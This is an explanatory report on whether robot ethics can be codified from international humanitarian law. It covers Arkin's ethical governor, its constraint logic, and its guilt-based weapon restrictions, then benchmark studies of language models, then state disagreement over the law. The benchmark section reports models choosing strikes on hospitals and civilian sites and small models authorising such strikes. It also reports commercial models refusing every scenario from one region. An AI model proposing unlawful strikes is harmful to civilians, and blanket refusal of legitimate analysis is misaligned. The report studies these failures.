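# Can machine ethics be codified across cultures? International law as a basis for robot behaviour, and the problem of everyday norms

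## What would it mean to give robots an agreed ethical code?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own behaviour conform to ethical rules. Robotics researchers took up the subject in the first decade of this century, when their machines began to leave the laboratory for homes, hospitals and battlefields. The rules must first be chosen, and people disagree about ethics both within and between societies. Some roboticists have therefore proposed borrowing rules from law that states have already agreed on, above all the international law on conduct in war. This approach looks much more promising for some robots than for others.

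*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses an armed drone as a test case for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders have sent the drone along a fixed flight path and authorised it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside certain zones. In the second zone, it detects an enemy convoy. A regional hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people lies to the north, and a taxi is waiting to the south. May the drone fire? The case is fictional but no longer far-fetched, because both sides in the war in Ukraine have deployed drones capable of advanced targeting and decision-making (Sheehan, 2025, *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*).

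Suppose a care robot in an elderly man's home reminds him to take his pills. He has skipped them for two days and has told the robot not to make a fuss. If his daughter rings and asks how he is, should the robot tell her about the pills? Researchers already simulate similar robots. The home robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) reminds a resident about medication, waits if the resident puts it off, and after three follow-ups starts to consider recording the matter and reporting it.

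To act well, both robots need facts and norms. The drone needs to find out whether the vehicles belong to the enemy, how many people are in the apartment building and how far a blast would reach. These facts may be very hard to obtain, but the drone's programmers can at least look up the norms. Treaties forbid attacks on civilians, limit the civilian harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause, and require the attacker to take care. The home robot needs to find out whether the father forgot his pills or refused them, whether he understands what they are for, and how dangerous it is to miss two days. It then needs to know how far an adult's right to refuse medicine extends, what his daughter is entitled to know, and whether to keep the father's confidence or be open with her, since she may have paid for the robot. Countries have their own laws on medical confidentiality, but no treaty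 covers what a household robot may tell a daughter, and even neighbouring families might well disagree about it.

### Basic terms

In this report, machine ethics concerns the conduct of the machine, not the ethics of the people who build or use it. It covers software that stops a drone from firing on a surrendered soldier, but not a scientist's choice of funding. Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist whose work is central to the proposal, told Ubois in an interview about one such choice, by a colleague who, as a Quaker, has refused military money throughout his career.

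Codification means stating norms explicitly enough that a person or program can apply them to a case. "Fight honourably" is a norm, and an army codifies part of it when it orders soldiers not to shoot an enemy who has surrendered. Most ethical codes are far less explicit than that order. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin lists four difficulties that researchers in machine ethics widely acknowledge. Ethical principles are nearly always abstract. Their conditions are imprecise and can change meaning with the context. The actions they recommend are often vague, so a robot could detect that a rule applies without being able to determine what to do. In a particular situation, the rules also often conflict, with nothing to show which should take precedence.

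A social norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about how to behave in a particular kind of situation. People uphold it through approval and disapproval. For example, visitors to a sickroom lower their voices, even though nobody has told them to and they won't be fined if they don't.

The law of armed conflict is the international rules on conduct in war. It forbids, for instance, attacking a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law, and many robotics papers use an older name, the laws of war. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission, and they must stay within the law. The drone's zones are rules of engagement. They would forbid an attack on the convoy ten kilometres further on, even though the law might permit it.

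Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most for an autonomous weapon.

- Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians: the drone may aim at the convoy but not at the taxi.
- Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage: two supply trucks would hardly justify a strike likely to bring down the apartment building.
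- Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker has a duty to take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm: the drone might wait until the convoy has driven clear of the hospital.

Arkin and his co-authors often use "proportionality" more loosely than the law does, to mean using no more force than the military objective requires. A strike can meet that standard and still fail the legal test if even the smallest weapon that would achieve the objective would kill too many bystanders.

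### Where the proposal came from

Arkin traces his interest to the first international symposium on roboethics, held in San Remo, Italy, in January 2004. The participants included people from the Pugwash movement of scientists concerned with weapons, representatives of the Geneva Conventions, and the Vatican. He told Ubois that he was also influenced by a video of an Apache helicopter firing on suspected insurgents who were planting bombs. Arkin thought that the crew had dealt correctly with the first two men, but that what followed came close to violating the Geneva Conventions. No robot took part, though he remarked that one could have.

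In 2006 Arkin took a three-part project to the U.S. Army Research Office that aimed to hold robots to the same law and rules of engagement as human soldiers, as Communications of the ACM reported. In *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, he called the component he had in mind an "artificial conscience". The first full statement was a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, in 2007. Its conclusions, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describe the work as very preliminary and subject to major revision. A book followed in 2009.

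Arkin accepted the existing law but wanted to improve compliance, because he thought soldiers under stress could not be relied on to follow it. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) cites a U.S. Army Surgeon General's office survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating noncombatants or unnecessarily damaging their property. Arkin hypothesised that a robot without fear or anger might behave better than the people it replaced, which he thought would be enough even if it was imperfect.

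In a later interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* by Weng (2017), Arkin defined an ethical robot as one that can keep to people's ethical and social norms, which means following international law in some cases and national or local law in others. He added that it should behave naturally around people and adhere to the same principles as an ethical person. This definition reaches well beyond war, covering both the drone and the care robot. It names a legal standard for each, but for the care robot the "social norms" part matters most, because the difficulty lies mostly in matters that no law regulates.

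### The proposal as an argument

Arkin's papers and interviews contain the proposal in scattered form. Set out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. The law of armed conflict is accepted across cultures.
2. It is explicit about what it forbids and what it requires.
3. Its domain is narrow enough to encode.
4. A machine can apply it.
5. A machine that applies it acts ethically.

Premise 1 is meant to address moral disagreement. Philosophers have not settled whether an act is right because of its outcome, because it respects people's rights, or because a person of good character would do it. Arkin and colleagues observe that culture and changing times often determine which of these frameworks people consider appropriate. They argue that war is an exception because states have been codifying its rules since the first Geneva Convention of 1864. The UNODA chapter draws the same contrast between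 machines in general, for which the right ethical framework is controversial, and the battlefield, where there is agreement on just war theory, the long Western tradition of thought about when and how war may be fought.

On premise 2, Arkin told Weng that the reasoning in his system "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". For example, a robot that sees a civilian or someone who has surrendered must not shoot.

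Premise 3 is a modest claim. Arkin has in mind narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, in open war between states. For each mission, the designers would select the few rules that bear on it. He told Weng that capturing all of the law of armed conflict, or all of human morality, was impossible at that point. He would keep such systems out of counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. Arkin calls this approach "bounded morality". The robot has rules for the situations it was built to handle, and he does not claim that it would be morally competent in others.

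Premise 4 combines two abilities the machine needs: to reason from the rules to a decision, and to perceive the facts to which the rules apply. Arkin has always presented the second as a bet on future technology. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explicitly assume that a machine can accurately tell targets from non-targets, and concede that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art when they wrote.

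Premise 5 could mean that a robot that keeps the law has done everything ethics asks of it, or only that keeping the law is the least it must do. Arkin and colleagues take the second, weaker view in their 2025 paper. They propose a readiness score for autonomous weapons in which 0 marks an illegal use and 1 marks minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer would define it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that baseline, and separate letters record ethical capabilities that the law does not demand. One of their examples is a child soldier who opens fire. The law may permit a soldier to shoot back in self-defence, but they still ask whether there was another option.

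A companion claim to the argument about war is that the norms of everyday life fail premises 1 to 3. They differ between cultures, so they are not generally accepted. They are mostly unwritten, so nobody can look up what they forbid. They also cover an open-ended range of situations. The drone's orders list three kinds of target, whereas the care robot may in a single week encounter skipped pills, a family quarrel, a visitor asking for money and a request to tell a white lie. If the claim is right, the care robot has no agreed set of rules to apply, so the question in premise 4, whether a machine can apply the rules, hardly arises.

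Arkin's own group has worked on a case of this kind, a robot that helps an older adult sort pills. No convention covers it, so Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. Lay respondents were generally wary of letting the robot deceive an older adult who was sorting badly, since a sorting mistake could be dangerous, and most of the ethical theories in the study also gave reasons for caution. These results are useful to a designer, but they only describe what the respondents think and do not bind anyone else.

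### One logic for war, another for care

The difference between the two robots also affects the choice of formal language. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner write that their military software requires only first-order predicate logic, because the law and the rules of engagement set out "relatively clearly" which actions they require or forbid. They add that deontic logic would suit the deeper reasoning needed for health care or more intimate human-robot interaction.

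First-order predicate logic is the standard logic of objects, their properties and their relations. It can express "every vehicle in this convoy carries troops", but it has no special vocabulary for duty, which deontic logic supplies. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, O(¬p), and permitted when its negation is not obligatory, ¬O(¬p).

One plausible reason the simpler logic would be enough for war is that the programmers have settled the moral question in advance. Given a rule against striking cultural property, the software only has to check whether the target is close to a protected building. If it is, the software blocks the strike without reasoning about the prohibition itself. The care robot cannot work this way so easily. What it owes the father depends on what he has agreed to and may change after his third refusal, and it has to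 be weighed against what the robot owes the daughter. Its program has to handle obligations and permissions that arise, lapse and conflict.

The two logics are less distinct than the remark suggests. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, an earlier report by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), allows the constraints on a weapon to be expressed in "propositional or deontic logic", and the 2025 paper names deontic logic as one way to formalise the law of armed conflict. Arkin told Weng that deontic logic "may or may not matter" and was just one approach. The remark about the two logics is probably best read as an estimate of how much reasoning each domain demands, and by that estimate care is harder.

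Arkin and colleagues believe that the ethical components of his military design are also suitable for homes and health care. The central component is the ethical governor, software that checks a proposed action against coded constraints and blocks it if it breaks one. This function is not specific to weapons. Arkin's laboratory has since adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that sits with people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and steps in when, for instance, the two start to shout at each other. Arkin told Weng that the group took the rules for this version from occupational therapy guides instead of the law of armed conflict.

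## How can the law of armed conflict be turned into rules a machine applies?

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's steam-engine governor, which kept the engine running within safe limits. In Arkin's version, a separate part of the robot's software, the behavioural controller, proposes an action, and the governor sits between that proposal and the weapons. In their 2012 paper, Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on" component, which can restrain a controller that has no ethical rules of its own.

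The governor must ensure that no response the robot carries out belongs to U, the set of all unethical lethal responses. In set notation, ρ ∉ U for every response ρ that the robot carries out. If the controller proposes a response in U, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, in which the robot does not fire.

A robot that never fires would meet this condition trivially. The condition also relies on doing nothing (ø) always being acceptable, which is plausible for a weapon but not for many other machines. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that may find that every available plan breaks some principle. An aircraft on a collision course cannot avoid the collision by doing nothing, so ETHAN ranks the plans and takes the least bad one. The governor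 never has to do this because it can always hold fire.

The condition does not specify what belongs in U. That has to come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which programmers enter one constraint at a time.

### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a small record with seven fields. Arkin and colleagues give an example that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Entry in the example |
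|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies now | Active |
| Brief description | Label for people to read | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal rule in words | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Lets the software order constraints by class | None shown |
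| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"TargetDiscriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The software uses only the logical form in its reasoning. It uses the descriptions to explain to an operator why it blocked an attack.

In this scheme, the law contributes only prohibitions, while the rules of engagement contribute both prohibitions and obligations. The prototype stores constraints from the law in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. It stores constraints from the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they change with each mission.

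### From proposal to permission

The governor then works through six steps.

1. The behavioural controller proposes an attack. In the tests it proposed attacking every enemy target that it had identified, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor data, mission orders and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the designated zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes them every time the controller proposes something.
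3. A constraint interpreter checks the prohibitions. The condition in each one must come out false, and a single true one blocks the attack.
4. If no prohibition applies, the interpreter checks the obligations. At least one must come out true, or the robot does not fire.
5. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon, a targeting pattern and a release position that will probably destroy the target with little civilian harm. If it finds no acceptable combination, the robot does not fire.
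6. A gate called the lethality permitter lets the attack through or suppresses it. When a constraint has blocked the attack, the governor reports which one to the robot's planning software, which informs the human commander.

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. If certainty about a target is too low, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look. If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the software reclassifies them as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner.

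Step 4 makes the governor stricter than the law. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, and a human soldier may fire on a lawful target without a specific order. The robot needs a positive instruction from its rules of engagement, so in this design the law can only prevent an attack.

### Soldiers at a funeral

Arkin and colleagues work through a case loosely based on a real event. A drone on a hunter-killer mission finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is in a zone where the drone may attack, so the controller proposes opening fire.

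The evidence generator asserts that the target is inside the zone, that the drone has identified it, that it is a gathering of soldiers, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. The interpreter tests these assertions against the active prohibitions. Both halves of the cultural property rule are true, so the attack lies in U. The governor suppresses the attack and passes on the reason.

Once the assertions are given, the logic is very simple. The people who prepared the assertions and the rule made the difficult decisions. The full description mentions buildings, and a cemetery is not a building, so someone had to decide that it counts as a cultural landmark. Someone also had to decide what "proximity" means. The formula contains no distance, only a statement that is true or false depending on a number elsewhere in the software. That number should arguably depend on the weapon. In the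 prototype's hypothetical figures, a chain gun damages structures within half a foot of the point of impact, and a 500-pound guided bomb damages them within 500 feet. Yet the constraint blocks the attack before the software begins selecting a weapon.

The formula also forbids more than the sentence it encodes, because it protects anyone standing near cultural property as well as the property itself. This is cautious, but an enemy who discovered the rule could shelter beside mosques and museums, so a commander might reasonably want a narrower one. The formula does not cover funerals, so it would not have protected the same soldiers if they had buried their comrade in an open field inside the zone.

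Lawyers and philosophers call a rule open-textured when applying its key words, such as "near", takes judgement. Encoding the rule still required that judgement, but the programmers made it once, in advance, for every cemetery the drone would fly over.

### Choosing the weapon

In the simulation of a convoy flanked by a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, no prohibition blocks the attack at the outset. The rules of engagement include an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so the case passes step 4 and reaches the collateral damage estimator.

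The software starts to weigh harms at this stage, which Arkin and colleagues base on Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are not disproportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths. The prohibitions remain absolute, and the software weighs harms only among the options they allow.

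The estimator begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, here the guided bomb, and tries one release position after another. It rejects positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, or the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify the deaths. No position spares everyone. The estimator eventually finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

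The result depends on a table in which the programmers matched five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage. At necessity level 1 the robot may cause no collateral damage, at level 2 only a low amount, and at level 5 a high amount. These values are hypothetical. Arkin told Weng that a person assigns the target's level. This means that much of the judgement about proportionality is complete before the drone identifies anything. It is harder to say whether a program could compute proportionality itself.

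The order in which the prototype searches also affects the outcome. It minimises harm across the release positions for one weapon, moves to a less powerful weapon only if the harm still exceeds what the table allows, and stops at the first weapon that passes. A Hellfire missile, with a hypothetical danger radius for noncombatants of 20 feet against the bomb's 2,000, might have spared the taxi. But the prototype gives the missile only a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, against 90 per cent for the bomb, and the bomb had already passed. A designer who gave more weight to the duty of precautions could have reversed the order of priority under the same law.

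### When the estimate was wrong

The governor relies on predictions that can be wrong, so a second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that turn out worse than expected. After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage and compares it with the estimate it made beforehand. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the adaptor increases a variable its designers call guilt. They say that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a number.

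As the number rises, the robot loses access to weapons. The designers group weapons by destructive power and give each group a threshold, with the lowest threshold for the most destructive group. During a mission the number can only go up. Once it reaches a maximum, the robot may not use any weapon until people have reviewed what happened, though it can still do reconnaissance.

Arkin and colleagues adapted the calculation from a psychological model of when people feel guilty. In simplified form, the guilt from one strike is

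guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the bad outcomes, θ is a threshold that operators can set for the robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. The full model also adds an operator's input to β.

In their example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75. The sum includes no threshold or operator input.

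| Outcome | Weight | Amount | Added after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The published arithmetic is correct: 0.75 × (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. This total exceeds the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter has to use Hellfire missiles at the next target, where more noncombatants die than predicted. This raises the total to its maximum, and the adaptor disables all the weapons.

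The paper describes the weights as arbitrary and as "illustrative placeholders only", and the results are sensitive to them. The same bombing would score 77 on a low-importance mission and 38.5 on a high-importance one. The third row contains 1 instead of 2 because the paper treats the error as a misestimate of a single magnitude. If the software counted both deaths as excess, as the row's definition suggests it might, the total would be 95.25, and one more small mistake would make the robot lose all its weapons.

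A noncombatant death within the permitted amount has a weight of 1, while one step of excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The trigger also responds only to harm beyond the estimate, so if the software correctly predicted ten civilian deaths, the variable might not change. A single friendly casualty disarms the robot at once, which reflects an army's concern for its own troops more than any rule protecting civilians.

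The law supplies the categories in the table (noncombatants, civilian property, and harm beyond what the military purpose justifies) but not the weights. Where armed forces have used such numbers, they have put them in their own orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by Gregory McNeal, who pieced together American practice from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians was classed as high in collateral damage and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Neither number is a legal limit. This is a problem for the proposal to rely on agreed law, because a programmer who needs a number has to take it from a source that other states never agreed to.

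### Overrides and responsibility

Operators can override the adaptor if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. The responsibility advisor, the component that deals with the people in command, handles these overrides. It uses case-based reasoning, comparing the present situation with stored examples instead of applying general rules. Arkin told Weng that his laboratory preferred this method because it could draw on the experience of legal, medical and military experts, and that the group had worked with snipers.

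A fourth component, ethical behavioural control, builds constraints into the individual behaviours that generate the robot's actions, so that fewer unethical proposals reach the governor. Arkin also kept machine learning out of the military system because he feared that a robot in the field might start to generalise about whom it could attack. The designers did plan for people to use the post-mission review to add new prohibitions, but they had not implemented this when they published.

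### What the simulations tested

The group ran all the military scenarios in MissionLab, its own simulation software. Arkin told Weng that the project was a proof of concept the team never intended to field, and that it ended around 2010. He encoded only the rules relevant to narrow missions and assumed that the robot could tell targets from non-targets.

Dennis and Fisher note that the governor is generally credited as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. They point out that its case studies supplied the necessary information at the start, so the drone did not have to recognise a cemetery from a camera image. The simulations therefore show that the software draws the right conclusions from correct assertions and that different assertions lead to different outcomes, but they do not show how often a real drone would produce correct assertions. Dennis and Fisher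 find the same gap in other ethical reasoning systems, which use very simple methods to gather evidence or assume that something else supplies it. They consider this part of the field particularly under-explored.

### Checking the mission before launch

The governor judges each attack as it arises. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and the defence contractor Raytheon instead try to prove, before a robot sets out, that its mission plan contains no path to a violation. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) model their robots on the hierarchy of a naval vessel. The lowest level carries out commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", the middle level conducts tasks such as searching an area, and the top level, where most of the ethical control takes place, corresponds to the ship's command.

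A mission at that level is a chart of goals joined by three kinds of arrow. The robot follows the "succeed" arrow when it has achieved a goal, "fail" when it has irrecoverably failed, and "constraint" when it detects that continuing would break an ethical rule. The "constraint" arrow is the main innovation because it lets the designer specify a separate response to a blocked attack, such as consulting a human commander before any use of lethal force. An ordinary planner might treat the blocked attack as just another failure and abort the mission.

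The researchers translate the chart into an ontology, a formal description of a set of things and the relations between them, written in the standard language OWL. One relation, "canExecute", links a vehicle to the goals it can complete. Another, "canIdentify", links it to the constraints it can recognise are about to be violated. Reasoning software can then check whether the vehicles are capable of the mission, whether any possible course of the mission would break a constraint, and whether at least one might achieve the goals.

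This gives stronger assurance than a set of successful simulations because it covers every path through the chart. It also suits the officers who have to use it, since they already plan missions as sequences of goals and contingencies. The group developed its approach from long experience with real machines, including sea trials of two underwater robots.

However, the proof covers only part of the law. The ontology records that a constraint exists and that a vehicle can recognise a looming breach, but it does not include the conditions that amount to a breach. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that others could develop those conditions separately. A planner could enter "do not attack civilians" as a constraint, declare that the drone can identify violations, and obtain a valid proof of compliance even if the drone cannot tell a farmer from a rifleman. The method also assumes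 that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

OWL does not treat a description as complete, so if a required element is missing from the plan, the software may infer that the element exists but hasn't been mentioned, instead of reporting an error. The researchers were exploring another language to avoid this.

Brutzman and colleagues are sceptical of robots that learn their behaviour from numerical rewards. Such a robot might learn to prioritise a mission goal over ethical restraint, and it is very hard to prove that it won't. Much recent work on military decision-making has nevertheless turned to a different kind of learned system.

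### Testing language models on the law

A large language model, an AI system trained on vast quantities of text, can respond to a description of a cemetery in ordinary words without a programmer having to define "proximity". But nobody can list its rules or prove that it will follow them, so researchers have to test how it behaves. The immediate use is in planning rather than in weapons. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project that uses language models to draft plans and orders for military commands.

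The simplest test is to ask a model for help with a war crime. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Some models refused tersely, while others explained which legal rule the request would break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explanatory refusals, at 80 per cent. The result is encouraging for plainly unlawful requests, but an officer planning an unlawful strike is unlikely to describe it as one.

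Drinkall therefore tested what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, went through a 14-turn crisis. Each turn, they chose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models and counted strikes on purely civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

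| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Six nations each take three actions in each of 14 turns, so a simulation contains up to 252 actions. Choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models strongly tended to avoid them. But they did not do so reliably, and a planner should obey a ban on bombing hospitals every time. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian target also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

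Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Drinkall also points out that the law of armed conflict addresses only human beings, so a machine can neither obey nor break it. This applies equally to the governor. The test therefore measures a model's tendency to propose actions that would risk breaking the law if a person approved them.

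*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three experts in military law first broke the legal principles down into checklists. The checklist for proportionality uses past cases to compare expected military advantage with anticipated civilian harm. A panel of three language models, all of which were also tested, then used the checklists to mark the answers. The panel therefore needs codified rules to mark a plan, even though a model can propose one without them, and the scores are only as good as the experts' decisions about what counts as excessive harm.

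Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three small ones between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. The leading models mostly went wrong in subtle cases, such as when they had to balance proportionality against several military objectives.

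Models that more often named the relevant constraint also complied more often. Li and colleagues infer that most violations arise from a model failing to identify that a rule applies, rather than identifying the rule and breaking it anyway. The governor has a similar weakness, because a prohibition can block an attack only if the evidence generator has posted the right assertion.

The study also casts doubt on refusals as a measure of respect for the law. The three closed commercial models refused every scenario derived from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, although the violence was comparable. The small models both refused least and complied least with the law, so Li and colleagues overstate their finding when they call refusal and compliance completely decoupled. Among the three commercial models, though, the one with the fewest refusals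 complied best.

These percentages need some caution because the paper is a preprint and the two highest-scoring models were also on the three-model panel that marked the answers. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March. The large gap between big and small models is probably more reliable than the exact ranking at the top.

That gap matters for a drone, which may lose its data link in combat and would then depend on a model small enough to carry on board. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a laptop and compressed them by storing their internal numbers less precisely. At the strongest compression, the compliance of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and it still took 17 seconds on average to decide, well over the five-second limit the researchers had set for combat. Even before compression, the small models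 frequently authorised direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign of taking their legal protection into account.

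## How far do states agree on the law of armed conflict?

The programmer of an ethical governor and the experts who mark a language model's answers both start from a statement of the law. Arkin's first premise is that cultures everywhere accept that law. States agree very widely on a small core of rules, but they agree less on the more detailed rules that a programmer needs.

### What states have signed

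The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 have 196 parties: every member of the United Nations, plus the Holy See, Palestine and the Cook Islands. They mainly protect people who are out of the fight or in enemy hands, such as the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. They also forbid attacks on civilian hospitals. A robot that refuses to bomb a hospital or shoot a wounded soldier is therefore following rules that every state has accepted.

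The Conventions contain little about how to attack a lawful target when civilians are nearby. States first set out distinction, proportionality and precautions in detail in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which had 174 parties by the mid-2020s, fewer than the Conventions. The states outside it include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey, several of which make and use armed drones on a large scale. In Arkin's convoy case, a universal treaty protects the hospital, but the people in the apartment building and the taxi depend on the Protocol, or on unwritten law if the drone belongs to a state that never joined.

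A state that stays out of the Protocol can still accept some of its rules. President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate in 1987, calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". His main complaint was that it would give irregular fighters the status of lawful combatants. The United States still accepts that it must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm.

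The United States has been less willing to accept the finer points. Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of that person's status. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* (2015), no such presumption existed outside the treaty. Under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A governor would apply this presumption as its default setting for an unidentified man in a field. American programmers who followed the manual would have had to change that setting in 2023, although no treaty had changed.

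Even parties to the Protocol do not all have the same obligations, because some attached conditions when they joined. The United Kingdom reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians by taking otherwise forbidden measures against enemy civilians, solely to stop the attacks. Most parties could write the ban on attacking civilians into the software as an absolute prohibition. A faithful British version would need an exception, though a government would presumably never let a drone decide when to apply it.

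### What binds states without a treaty

States outside the Protocol are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Custom has no official text, so a programmer has to rely on somebody's account of it. The best known is *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), a study that Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck edited for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The study, which took almost ten years, lists 161 rules, including distinction (Rule 1), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions (Rule 15). Two further volumes contain the evidence from military manuals, legislation, court cases and official statements.

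The list looks like what a programmer would want, since it is numbered, short and meant to apply to everyone. The United States objected to how the editors compiled it. In a letter of November 2006, later published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, John Bellinger of the State Department and William Haynes of the Defense Department argued that the study gave too much weight to what states write and too little to what they do in combat. They also thought it relied too heavily on statements by non-governmental organisations and the Red Cross itself, and neglected the practice of the states with the most experience of war.

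Bellinger and Haynes's strongest objection was that the study inferred legal belief from practice, although the second half of the definition requires states to accept a practice as law. An army might order its drones to stay 500 metres away from every mosque because it wants good relations with the local population. If many armies did the same, their manuals would show a common practice, but not that anyone thought the law required it.

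Henckaerts replied in the same journal that manuals are official acts of states, that the study had also examined conduct in the field, and that every state, including those that rarely fight wars, has a legal interest in how they are fought. The dispute is partly about who makes the law. If the practice of experienced military powers counts for more, a few governments can keep a rule from becoming custom even when most others support it.

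In the American letter, Bellinger and Haynes tested the method on only four rules, none of which was distinction, proportionality or precautions. One was Rule 45, which forbids methods of warfare that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, whatever the military gain. They denied that customary law contained such an absolute ban. A governor built from the Red Cross list would block such an attack at the prohibition stage, while one built on the American view could go on to weigh the damage against the military advantage. The dispute therefore does not undermine the main rules, but it means a programmer cannot treat all 161 rules as agreed law.

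### One rule, two robots

States can also accept the same rule but interpret it differently. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Israel has not joined the Protocol, but its Supreme Court treated this rule as customary law in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, and the United States accepts a version of it. Neither the treaty nor customary law defines a "direct part".

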